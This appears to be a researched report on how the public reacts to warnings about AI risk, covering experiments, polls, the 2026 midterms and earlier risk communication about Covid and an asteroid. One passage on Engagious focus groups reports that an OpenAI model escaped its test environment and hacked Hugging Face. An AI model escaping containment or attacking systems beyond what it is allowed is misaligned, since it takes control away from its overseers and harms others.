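A fear appeal is a message that tries to change attitudes or behaviour by describing a threat. In 1992, the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed an influential account of how such messages work. People first judge how severe the threat is and whether it could affect them. If it frightens them, they consider whether anything would reduce the danger and whether they could do it themselves. If they think both are true, they try to deal with the danger. Otherwise, they try to get rid of the fear by avoiding the subject or deciding that the warning is exaggerated.

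In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 127 articles on fear appeals, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. On average, people who received a fear appeal scored 0.29 standard deviations higher on measures of attitudes, intentions and behaviour than people in a comparison group. This is a small effect. A randomly chosen person who received the appeal would score higher than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the appeal did nothing. The effect was 0.43 when the message also told people that they could do something effective, and 0.21 when it didn't. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

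Many of those messages concerned health risks that people can reduce by themselves, for example by giving up smoking, whereas nobody can prevent an AI catastrophe that way. Climate change is a closer comparison. In *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, Sinclair, Mann and Falk (2025) tested 17 ways of encouraging climate action with 7,624 people. These included stressing that the problem was relevant to participants, asking them to think about the future, and stressing that their actions would work. Messages about social relevance did the most to make people share news articles, so believing that action works may not matter most when a problem needs many people to act.

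The sentence that made Jacob Coxon's warning famous in September 2026 described an enormous threat but offered readers nothing to do about it. News articles can show frightened readers where to direct their concern, without campaigning, by naming the bill under discussion, the committee that will vote on it and the date of the vote.

### Testing warnings about extinction

Researchers have often tested AI warnings by asking people for their views, showing them a warning and then asking again. In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise public awareness of existential risks, did this with seven articles and videos from outlets including CNN, Fox News and The Economist. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares,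 the book's co-author, gave the talk, and Greg Kestin presented counterarguments on stage.

Two other studies had people read about AI's dangers. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes people's opinions, but they also gave one group a "Doomsday" packet of articles about catastrophic risks. In *What's scaring people about AI?*, Travis M. reports a study in which people read about 16 AI risks.

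| Study | People | Warning | Change afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Observatory | 350 Americans, 50 for each item | One news article or video | Average estimate of extinction risk up by 4 to 11 percentage points; concern up by 0.7 to 1.5 points out of 10 |
| Kestin and Soares | 89 people who chose to attend | An event of about an hour | Average estimate of the risk up from 50.5% to 56.9% |
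| Hou and colleagues | 97 Americans | Excerpts from three articles | More negative view of AI's effect on society; less confidence in safety testing |
| Travis M. | 403 Americans | Short descriptions of 16 risks | No rise in general concern |

None of these results comes from a comparison with people who saw no warning. Hou and colleagues had other groups read neutral explanations of AI, but they judged the Doomsday packet only by how its own readers' answers changed. People who answer the same question before and after reading something alarming may guess what answer the researchers expect. Hou and colleagues also asked different questions about safety testing before and after the reading, always in the same order, so some of the fall in confidence may reflect the questions. Their finding about opinions of AI's effect on society is more convincing, because the data fitted a change in opinion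 about 147,000 times better than no change.

The Harvard audience was also unusual. Its average estimate of the risk before anyone spoke was 50.5%, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 averaged 16.2%. The randomised experiments by Hoes and Gilardi are better evidence that extinction warnings raise worry.

Kestin and Soares provide some evidence about who changes their mind. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer before and after, 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it. Nine of the 15 who said they had known little about the subject raised their estimate. None of the ten self-described experts did, and two lowered theirs. These groups are small, and people rated their earlier knowledge only after the event, which may have affected their ratings.

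The specialists Field surveyed also hardly changed their opinions after reading a short passage, either one by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, or a comparison news article that didn't mention existential risk. A warning probably has the most effect on people hearing the argument for the first time. That might also explain why Travis M. found no rise, since 55% of the participants were highly concerned about AI's effects on society before they read anything, and many of the risks, such as scams and job losses, were already familiar.

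The Observatory's surveys also hint at the effect of ordinary news coverage. Before showing people anything, it asked them to name three events that might cause human extinction within a century. About 6.9% mentioned AI in December 2022 and 12.3% in April 2023. ChatGPT became famous between the two surveys, so people may have been reacting to the product as well as to the news about it.

The way a writer describes a risk also affects how concerned readers become. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment led by Tabi Ward with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. Each read one short story about a danger such as deepfakes, harmful chatbots or AI-designed chemical weapons. Some versions described a single victim, and others gave statistics about the size of the problem. Every story raised concern, but those with a victim raised significantly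 more, apparently because readers found them more vivid. The most compelling was an invented story about someone harmed by a nerve agent that AI had designed.

Ward found that a story about one victim worries readers more than a statistic does, even though they learn less from it about the size of the danger and nothing about its probability. Reporters and editors who use such a story to explain a remote risk should put the estimated odds close to it and say if the victim is imaginary.

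### Warnings about jobs

In an experiment described in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave 2,440 American adults either no forecast or a forecast that transformative AI would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060. Taken together, the forecasts made people more worried about unemployment but didn't change their support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining.

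Bringing the date closer did not generally make people more worried either. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* reports that people worried slightly more about job losses forecast for 2060 than for 2026. Perhaps they found the nearer date hard to believe. Menon and Zhang ran the survey in March 2024, when mass automation within two years sounded much less plausible than it did by the end of 2026, so a forecast of early job losses might have a stronger effect now.

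*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, conducted with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. The researchers randomly assigned people to read either nothing or one of three statements by a fictitious politician. The pessimistic statement predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers. The optimistic one predicted new jobs and promised to promote AI, and the balanced one combined the two. Participants then said whether politicians should intervene, gave their reasons, and could choose one of three petitions to sign on Change.org.

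The table shows the difference each statement made, in percentage points, compared with reading nothing.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Mentioned job losses | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |

Among people who read no statement, 64% already wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The pessimistic statement therefore strengthened an existing demand for government action without making people more willing to take part. It also had little effect on which policies they preferred. Support for regulation, redistribution and education rose slightly after all three statements, including the optimistic one.

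For newsrooms, the most interesting result is that the balanced statement made people more likely to want intervention but less willing to sign a petition. The fall in willingness came mainly from people who had no clear opinion about AI and jobs beforehand. A reader who has just learned that the future of work is uncertain may reasonably want to wait before signing.

Stated willingness was also a poor predictor of behaviour. Almost 43% of the whole sample said they would sign a petition, but only around 3% did. The survey company allowed the petition link only on the last screen, which probably reduced the number of signatures. Even so, the gap is a reason to distrust any study that measures only what people say they would do.

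About two months later, Battiston and colleagues resurveyed 2,991 of the participants and found no difference between the groups in their demand for intervention. By then Donald Trump had won the American election and the German government had fallen. The smaller sample also made the second survey less precise. If the groups had kept their original proportions, the standard error of the difference between the pessimistic and control groups would have been about 2.4 percentage points. Battiston and colleagues would probably have noticed if the full 6.7-point effect had lasted, but they could easily have missed a third of it.

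A warning about a person's own work may have more influence on policy views. Battiston and colleagues cite an experiment by Anelli and colleagues, who showed workers a video of a language model doing the most frequent core task of their occupation. The video changed support for taxing automation and regulating AI, but not for traditional redistribution. Personal plans seem harder to change. Before the current wave of AI, telling American workers how likely automation was to eliminate jobs in their occupation changed which taxes and benefits they preferred and made them more likely to say they would join a union. It did not change their plans to retrain.

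### Do warnings of extinction fail to mobilise people?

Some people who want stricter rules for AI think campaigners should talk less about extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) gives three psychological reasons: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. For example, a father can easily imagine his child becoming attached to a chatbot, but he has no experience that resembles losing control of a superintelligence.

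Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four of the messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Messages about extinction ranked last overall, and last or second-last in most demographic groups.

This kind of ranking can't show that the extinction messages failed, because someone who found all 18 messages persuasive would still have had to reject one in every question. The test had no control group, and it measured which messages people preferred rather than what they did afterwards. It also used only three messages per theme, and one badly received message pulled down the score for mental health. The high score for jobs should also be read with caution, because focus group participants who cared deeply about their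 jobs rarely saw the danger as a reason for political action. Similarly, in an experiment by Battiston and colleagues, a gloomy statement about jobs did not make people more willing to sign a petition.

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, ran a more direct test in March 2026. The forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes it as a randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different AI harms and then reported how willing they were to act. On an index where environmental harms scored 100, job losses scored 58 and extinction 14. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

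This is the best evidence that extinction is a poor recruiting message, but the post uses it to argue for that view and omits the size of the effects. The index may express each effect as a share of the largest one. If so, and if warnings about environmental harms raised willingness to act by 20 percentage points, warnings about extinction raised it by 2.8. If the environmental warnings raised it by only two points, the gap between the messages would hardly matter.

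The post also compares a London protest against extreme AI risks, which drew about 300 people, with a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, which collected more than 1,800 signatures. That comparison is unfair to the protesters, because travelling to a march takes much more effort than signing a petition. The petitioners also had better reason to expect success, because a town can stop a data centre but no single council can stop superintelligence.

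The opposing view is that warnings of extinction work when people trust the source, but the evidence for it is mixed. In the Existential Risk Observatory's tests, 52% of people who read an Economist article ranked AI higher among extinction threats afterwards, compared with about 30% for each of two Fox News items. More than 80% of participants expressed some trust in The Economist, while the figures for the Fox News items were 55% and 62%. But the items also differed in content and length, so trust may not explain the gap. Trust also didn't predict how much people raised their estimates of the extinction risk. The Fox video raised them about as much as the Economist article did, and one of two articles in Time, a trusted magazine, had one of the smallest effects.

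Which sources people trust also depends on their politics. In two rounds in July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages about AI risk to focus groups of conservatives and liberals, who turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt. The first script described in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) argued that catastrophe was a serious possibility because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

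For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Participants then found catastrophe much more plausible, and many were horrified. Most had not heard of the incident, which suggests that fewer people knew about the summer's security failures than the amount of news coverage might imply. Engagious also changed other parts of the script and had no control group, so the account of the incident may not explain the whole change. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that famous names are the best evidence for a sceptical audience.

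Focus group participants also supported specific safety rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Campaigners who want companies to report dangerous incidents may therefore not need to persuade anyone that AI could cause extinction. They probably would need to if they wanted to ban superintelligence, because job losses and chatbots that harm children are poor arguments for such a drastic step.

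There is stronger evidence that extinction is a weak theme for recruiting the public than that a trusted source can fix this. To test the effect of credibility, a study would have to give randomly chosen groups the same extinction warning attributed to different sources, and none of these studies did. Still, extinction warnings raise worry at least briefly, so it goes too far to say that they simply fail. Trippenbach and colleagues also published their argument in November 2025, before the incidents that made the danger easier to imagine.

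These studies mostly treat greater concern as the sign that a message has worked, which suits campaigners who want more people to sign or march. Reporters need to know whether an article gives readers a more accurate picture, which for some readers would mean worrying less. An experiment designed for newsrooms could randomly assign readers to see the same article with a forecast of either 1% or 10%. If both groups were equally worried afterwards, readers would have learned almost nothing from the forecast.

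## Why do more people fear AI than treat it as a priority?

In a poll of 3,008 registered American voters, a quarter said AI was likely to wipe out humanity but didn't count it among their two most important issues. The magazine The Argument ran the poll between 29 May and 3 June 2026, and *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes it. In all, 27% called extinction from AI likely, and 6% named AI as a top issue.

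These figures imply that only about 2% of voters both thought AI likely to end humanity and made it a top issue. Among those who thought extinction likely, about 7% (2 out of 27) made AI a top issue, compared with about 5% (4 out of 73) of everyone else. Rounding could shift either figure by a few points, but expecting AI to end humanity seems to have made very little difference to a voter's priorities. The 25% who thought extinction likely but didn't make AI a top issue may still care about it, because a voter who ranked AI third, after prices and health care, would be among them.

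### Is fear of extinction growing?

The steepest rise is in surveys by the Existential Risk Observatory, which ask people to name three possible causes of human extinction and don't mention AI. The share who named AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in August 2026, a month before Jacob Coxon's warning.

The latest ten-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance alone, since the margin of error is about seven points with 300 people in each survey. But the Observatory recruits through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and its users may follow technology more closely than most Americans. The Observatory itself doesn't consider the 34% very meaningful on its own, partly because some participants don't take the questions seriously. People can also list AI without expecting it to kill anyone, because even someone who puts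 the total risk of extinction at one in a million has three blanks to fill in on the survey.

YouGov measures worry more directly by asking how concerned people are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". In April 2023, 46% of the 20,810 adults surveyed were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). In November the figure was 43% (YouGov). MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* gives 36% for a survey at the end of 2024 with nearly the same wording, so worry about extinction may have fallen before it rose.

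Liberals and conservatives then diverged. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. Conservative concern may have dipped and recovered in between.

### What people said after Coxon's warning

At least five national polls followed in September. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival. In a Politico poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk (The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most people worried about AI harming humans, but Americans wanted to slow its development rather than stop it. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026)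 describes an AP-NORC Center poll about the pace of development. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a poll for The Economist on how serious the risks are.

| Poll | Date in September 2026 | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | 13–15 | The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% "almost certain", 20% "significant", 26% moderate |
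| CBS News | Published 18 | Whether AI models will "act on their own to harm people" | Most were worried |
| Economist/YouGov | 18–21 | How serious AI risks are | "Very serious" for 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents, 29% of Republicans |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 | The speed of AI development in the US | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 | Whether future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |

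Quinnipiac asked about concern and The Argument asked about likelihood, so the gap between their results, 73% and 27%, doesn't show that fear has nearly tripled since June. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10%, as Evan Hubinger does, could truthfully say that they are very concerned, that the risk is significant, and that extinction is not likely. That person would be in Quinnipiac's 73% and Politico's 63%, but not in The Argument's 27%.

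Poll results also depend on small differences in wording. The 53% in YouGov's 2025 poll who thought AI might destroy humanity rated this "at least somewhat likely", which is a lower threshold than "likely". Politico's 63% includes everyone who chose "moderate", and without them it is 37%. Quinnipiac's question covers anything that "could potentially" threaten survival, including people using AI as a weapon. In the same poll, 52% said they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own, so it would be wrong to report the 73% as fear of runaway superintelligence.

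Wording doesn't always change the result. In a second poll in April 2023, YouGov moved the extinction question elsewhere in the survey, dropped an earlier question about AI overtaking human intelligence, and first let people say that extinction from AI was impossible. The result was again 46%. YouGov also tried three descriptions of a proposed six-month pause in AI development, including one with critics' arguments against it, and support stayed between 57% and 61%.

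### Did the warning change opinion?

Quinnipiac asked in both March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In September 53% expected more harm, which Quinnipiac describes as little changed. This is the cleanest before-and-after comparison because the pollster and question were the same. But the question covers only daily life, so it could miss growing fear of superintelligence among people who still find chatbots useful at work.

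Views on the pace of AI show no obvious jump either. In February, 63% of adults said AI was advancing too quickly (Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026)), against AP-NORC's 64% in September. The match is partly an accident, because Pew recorded 16% who were not sure and AP-NORC reported almost nobody in that position. Among people who gave Pew a definite answer, the share was

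63 / (63 + 2 + 19) = 0.75

or 75%, well above AP-NORC's figure. That isn't evidence of a fall, since the two pollsters asked in different ways, but it does make a large rise harder to believe.

YouGov's extinction question can't settle the matter, because the two published results for liberals and conservatives are three years apart. In a September headline, YouGov described concerns as "rising quickly", but the summer's security incidents could have caused a rise as easily as Coxon. The Observatory's August survey would be a good baseline for a repeat survey.

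### Why fear doesn't become a priority

Lack of awareness doesn't explain the gap well. In a 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 78% of Americans said they had heard at least a moderate amount about AI.

A better explanation is AI's distance from daily life. Kobe Yank-Jacobs and Lakshya Jain of The Argument think the danger stays theoretical for people until they see AI affecting their own lives, and Yank-Jacobs worries that it will take a crisis to change this. In an April Fox News poll, voters said AI did more harm than good to privacy by a margin of 50 points and to job creation by 35, but to people's daily lives by only five (Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*). Polls about jobs show the same pattern. In March, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs (Quinnipiac University Poll (2026)), but in the 2024 survey that MarketingProfs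 reported, 72% were not concerned about losing their own job or hours to it.

These last two surveys are more than a year apart, and the distance may be shrinking. More than half of Quinnipiac's respondents now expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Using AI doesn't seem to reassure people either. In 2023, 63% of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Age probably explains part of that difference, since adults under 30 were twice as likely to be concerned as those over 65.

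People may also feel that they can't do anything about AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who fears that self-driving lorries will take his job and who also mentioned *The Terminator*, as saying, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Voting may not seem to help either, since 39% of adults in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party to handle AI well, and the rest were almost evenly divided between trusting the Democrats (23%), the Republicans (21%) and both equally. Voters who think extinction is likely still have good reason to vote on other issues if they see no candidate who would make it less likely.

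The gap looks wider because people can say they are concerned about any number of issues but can choose only two as their top issues. If voters spread their two choices evenly over 15 issues, each issue would get about 13%, so AI's 6% is low but not extremely low. Some voters may also have chosen the economy because they worried that AI would threaten their jobs.

Even among possible causes of extinction, AI is only one of several that people worry about. In April 2023, it ranked fifth of nine threats by concern, behind nuclear weapons, world war, a pandemic and climate change. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) let people pick up to three likely causes of extinction from a list, and 55% chose nuclear war and 34% climate change. Presumably, few of them spend much time thinking about either.

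Finally, respondents face no consequences for giving an alarming answer. The 2023 list included an alien invasion, and 25% of Americans said they were at least somewhat concerned that one would end the human race. The same poll found slightly less concern about human extinction from any cause (43%) than about extinction from AI (46%), even though the first category includes the second. YouGov took this as a sign that merely mentioning a cause makes people more likely to say that it concerns them. Politico's 17% is also difficult to take literally. If one adult in six really thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, it should have shown in how people saved, worked and voted.

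Careless survey answers can't fully explain these results, because random replies would not have produced the same 46% twice or a 19-point rise among liberals alone. Many people probably do have the worry, but only weakly.

### The midterms as a test

The elections of 3 November 2026, eight weeks after Coxon's post, made voters weigh AI against other concerns, such as lower prices. Two polls of voters gave very different results. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent" among the issues that drove people's votes (Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). In NBC's exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor (Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*). Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) also relied on exit polls, in which a majority called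 data centres a top issue.

Both polls could be right. If every voter considered prices, health care and data centres major factors, but prices mattered most to all of them, asking about each factor separately would put data centres at 100%, while asking only for the main reason would put them at zero. Cygnal's kind of question is more informative for an editor or politician who has to choose between issues, though NBC's kind is better at detecting an issue that could matter later.

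When AI was on the ballot by itself, voters were decisive, and the side that opposed development won 40 of 41 local contests over data centres. This fits the explanations based on distance and lack of action, because a data centre is nearby and can raise household electricity bills, and the ballot offered a way to stop it. A May Gallup survey had found that seven in ten Americans opposed a data centre in their own community (Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026)), and big majorities of voters said the same on election day (CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026)). But these contests can't show which explanation matters more, because they combined a nearby danger with a clear remedy.

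The effect on races between candidates is much less certain. Chow (2026) argues in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres helped the Democrats win. Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won the races for governor in Texas, Ohio and Georgia (PBS News, *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead*, 2026). In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews ran advertisements calling the Republican senator Darlene Graham "Data Center Darline", and won. Newsweek calculated that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the day after the election had records of supporting faster AI adoption.

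That last figure needs to be compared with the share of all House Republicans who had such records. If most of them did, most of those who lost would too, whatever voters thought about AI. Democrats were also winning almost everywhere that night, partly because of Trump's unpopularity and the cost of living. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concludes that AI doesn't seem to have decided people's votes except in certain local races and ballot measures. This judgement is more credible because Hashim's publication covers AI and had good reason to call this "the AI election". A stronger test would compare equally competitive districts with and without a disputed data centre.

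The ballot measures were about land, water and electricity, not extinction. Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, said voters felt that "the world was spinning faster" and slipping out of their control, and weren't angry about any one thing happening with AI. Fear of catastrophe may have added to that mood.

Low salience also didn't protect the industry. When Cygnal asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, voters put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Quinnipiac had found 86% support for making AI developers meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed them down. An opinion that few people vote on can still shape a law if a majority holds it and organised groups press for it. Gage counts $72.3 million in spending by AI-focused political committees, including $44.4 million from groups that favour safety rules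 or oppose the industry's power. Hashim now expects Congress to pass a strong AI bill early in 2027, though Trump would have to sign it.

### What a party divide would change

Concern about AI didn't follow party lines until recently. In Clearer Thinking's October 2025 study of 16 AI risks, political alignment had no significant effect on people's overall concern. In a poll from 29 May to 1 June 2026, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of five points (YouGov 2026). In AP-NORC's late September poll, the figures were 76% and 54%, a gap of 22 points.

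The two pollsters' methods differ, and AP-NORC's overall figure was lower than the 71% YouGov found in early May. That could explain some of the Republican fall, but it can't easily explain why the Democratic figure rose. The timing fits the idea that voters follow their own party's leaders, since Trump dismissed the extinction warning in September while dozens of Democrats in Congress called for action. But liberals' worry about extinction had risen over three years, and nobody has published monthly figures that would show when the parties' views diverged.

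The partisan divide is smaller on some questions than on others. In Politico's poll, 60% of people who had voted for Trump in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris's voters. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a priority. In Newsweek's ratings of members of Congress, the parties were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, and far apart only on data centres.

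If the parties do move apart on the danger itself, AI will probably get steadier coverage. Reporters favor conflict, and parties produce hearings, bills and campaign advertisements all year, so coverage would depend less on events like a dramatic resignation, and attention could outlast the usual cycle of alarm and boredom. This split may have begun. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026), the Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan argued that voters had backed guardrails for AI and that her party couldn't wait until 2028 to deliver them.

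Partisan coverage would also be a worse guide to the risk. Stories would tend to be about which party was winning, and many readers would judge a warning by who repeated it. A Republican who heard about extinction mainly from Democrats might discount good evidence, and a Democrat might accept a weak forecast because Trump had mocked it. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-leaning ones between 2022 and 2024, so the two sides' positions may not have settled.

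Many people who worry about AI have no obvious way to vote on it, because neither party has yet won the public's trust on the subject. Only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans think their own party would handle AI better, and Trahan, a Democrat, wrote her main AI bill with a Republican, Jay Obernolte.

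## What do earlier warnings about uncertain dangers teach?

People who argue about AI coverage often compare AI with an earlier danger, usually one that turned out the way they expect AI to. Matt Shumer's essay compared AI with Covid as it stood in February 2020, and Shakeel Hashim chose climate change. Sceptics prefer the year 2000 computer problem, which many people remember as a false alarm. These comparisons can't settle whether the warnings about AI are right, but reporters made different mistakes with each danger and can avoid repeating them whatever AI turns out to do.

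### Covid and the wait for proof

Scott Alexander's *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (Slate Star Codex, 2020) lists examples of American news outlets playing down the new coronavirus early that year. Vox asked in a tweet whether it would be a deadly pandemic and answered "No." The Daily Beast complained that the virus was dominating headlines while flu was "the real threat", and the New York Times ran an article called "The pandemic panic".

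Alexander blamed journalists for how they handled uncertainty about the virus. They waited for proof that it would be a disaster, and until they had that proof they wrote as if there were nothing to prepare for. He thought the usual explanation, that journalists and their experts had made bad predictions, let them off too easily, because almost everyone had made the same mistake. On 20 February, superforecasters gave only a 3% chance that there would be more than 200,000 cases a month later, and there were. The stock market had reached a record high eight days before that forecast.

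Two people can agree on a probability and still make opposite decisions. Alexander once surveyed a forum about cryonics, the practice of freezing people's brains after death in the hope that someone will revive them. Regular users, many of whom had paid for the service, gave it a 12% chance of working, while a comparison group with no interest in cryonics gave it 15%. The people who had paid thought a 12% chance was worth the money.

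Alexander wanted reporters to ask epidemiologists how confident they were, not to overrule them. If the experts put the chance of disaster at 10%, he thought the headline should have announced a 10% chance of a pandemic that would kill hundreds of thousands of people and wreck the economy. A journalist at UnHerd, who took the criticism personally, pointed out that people don't play Russian roulette even though they have an 83% chance of surviving.

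Kelsey Piper's article of 6 February, also in Vox, came close to what Alexander wanted. Piper wrote that the virus probably wouldn't become a nightmare pandemic but still could, then urged readers in another article to buy essential supplies. The advice was right even though the forecast was wrong. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci also told people to prepare that February. In 2014 Tufekci had given a similar warning about Ebola, citing an official projection of a million cases by the end of the year, but there were only about 30,000. Alexander doesn't count this as a failed prediction, because Tufekci had said only that Ebola might become a catastrophe.

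His examples of bad coverage come from a list of embarrassing headlines, so they can't show how common such coverage was. The 3% estimate is also a problem for his argument, because a reporter who had asked the best forecasters wouldn't have got the 10% figure for that headline. However, those forecasters were asked only about the number of cases within a month.

The warning about Covid was easier to judge than warnings about AI are. By February 2020 the virus had already overwhelmed hospitals in Wuhan, officials were publishing new case counts every day, and doctors knew from earlier epidemics which precautions might help. Anyone who doubted the warning could find out within weeks whether it was right. AI hasn't caused a catastrophe in one city that reporters from elsewhere could visit. Covid shows why a 10% chance of disaster should be taken seriously, but it isn't evidence that the chance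 of an AI disaster is 10%.

### An asteroid with an agreed scale

Reporters handled another small probability much better in early 2025. A telescope in Chile had detected the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, and astronomers soon calculated that it had about a 0.05% chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032. Borzych (2025) used 36 interviews and about 900 emails to reconstruct what followed in *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*. Such estimates normally fall as astronomers collect more observations, but this one passed 1% in late January. It peaked at 3.1% on 18 February and was down to 0.004% six days later.

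A probability can rise like this even if the asteroid is going to miss. Suppose astronomers know only that it will cross a line 100 Earth-widths long, that every point on the line is equally likely, and that Earth is somewhere on it. The chance of a collision is 1 in 100. Better observations shorten the line to 33 Earth-widths, and Earth is still on it, so the chance rises to 1 in 33, or about 3%. The next observations shorten the line to ten Earth-widths, and Earth is no longer on it, so the chance falls to zero. Scientific American compared Earth to a bull's-eye, which takes up more of the area the bullet might hit as the forecast of the bullet's path improves.

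Astronomers report these risks on the Torino scale, which combines the likelihood of a collision and the damage it would do into one whole number. The International Astronomical Union adopted the scale in 1999. The table summarises NASA's version.

| Level | Category | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No hazard | Almost no chance of a collision, or an object too small to do much damage |
| 1 | Normal | A routine discovery, with no cause for public concern |
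| 2 | Meriting attention by astronomers | A somewhat close pass, with no cause for public concern |
| 3–4 | Meriting attention by astronomers | At least a 1% chance of local (3) or regional (4) destruction; the public should pay attention if it is less than a decade away |
| 5–7 | Threatening | A serious but uncertain threat, ranging from regional devastation to global catastrophe |
| 8–10 | Certain collision | A collision will happen and cause local (8), regional (9) or global (10) disaster |

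Critics of the original asteroid impact scale said it was scaring people, according to MIT News' *Revised asteroid scale aids understanding of impact risk*. It had described levels 2 to 4 as "meriting concern". In 2005 its creator, Richard Binzel, and other astronomers announced a revision that changed the wording but not the calculations. The new version says these levels merit attention from astronomers and that further observations will probably bring the level down to 0.

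2024 YR4 reached level 3. When its estimated chance of impact passed 1%, that also triggered notifications to other parts of the US government and to the United Nations, which space agencies had agreed on years earlier. On the day the risk peaked, three centres independently calculated it at 3.1%, 2.8% and 2.3%. The European Space Agency (ESA) advised its partners to mention that a 1% chance of impact is also a 99% chance of a miss. In January a NASA analyst had given a 70% chance that the estimate would go above 1%, so the rise didn't surprise the officials in charge.

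Borzych found that most of the coverage was factual. One newspaper added several countries to an amateur's map of places the asteroid might hit, and some smaller papers copied the altered map. Borzych was working for the NASA office that had coordinated the response, so his verdict that it was "generally a public relations success" is not independent. He also assessed the articles, not what readers understood from them.

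When the estimate fell, reporters had a clear end to the story. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* reports that observations the day after the peak halved the agency's figure. The asteroid still had a 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon until observations with the James Webb Space Telescope ruled that out too (NASA, 2026). *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026) reports that it can't hit Earth or the Moon for at least 100 years. Ruling out an impact doesn't make the earlier 3.1% estimate a mistake, because about 97 of every 100 asteroids with a 3% chance of hitting Earth should miss.

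AI has no equivalent of this method. The highest of the three centres' estimates on the peak day was 1.35 times the lowest, while named experts' estimates of an AI catastrophe range from effectively zero to 99%. Asteroids follow laws of motion that astronomers have tested for centuries, and a few more nights at a large telescope can settle whether one will hit. Binzel told CNN, as reported by Smithsonian Magazine, that an asteroid either hits or misses and any number in between is "just the space of your uncertainty". An AI catastrophe will also either happen or not, but nobody knows which observations would remove the uncertainty.

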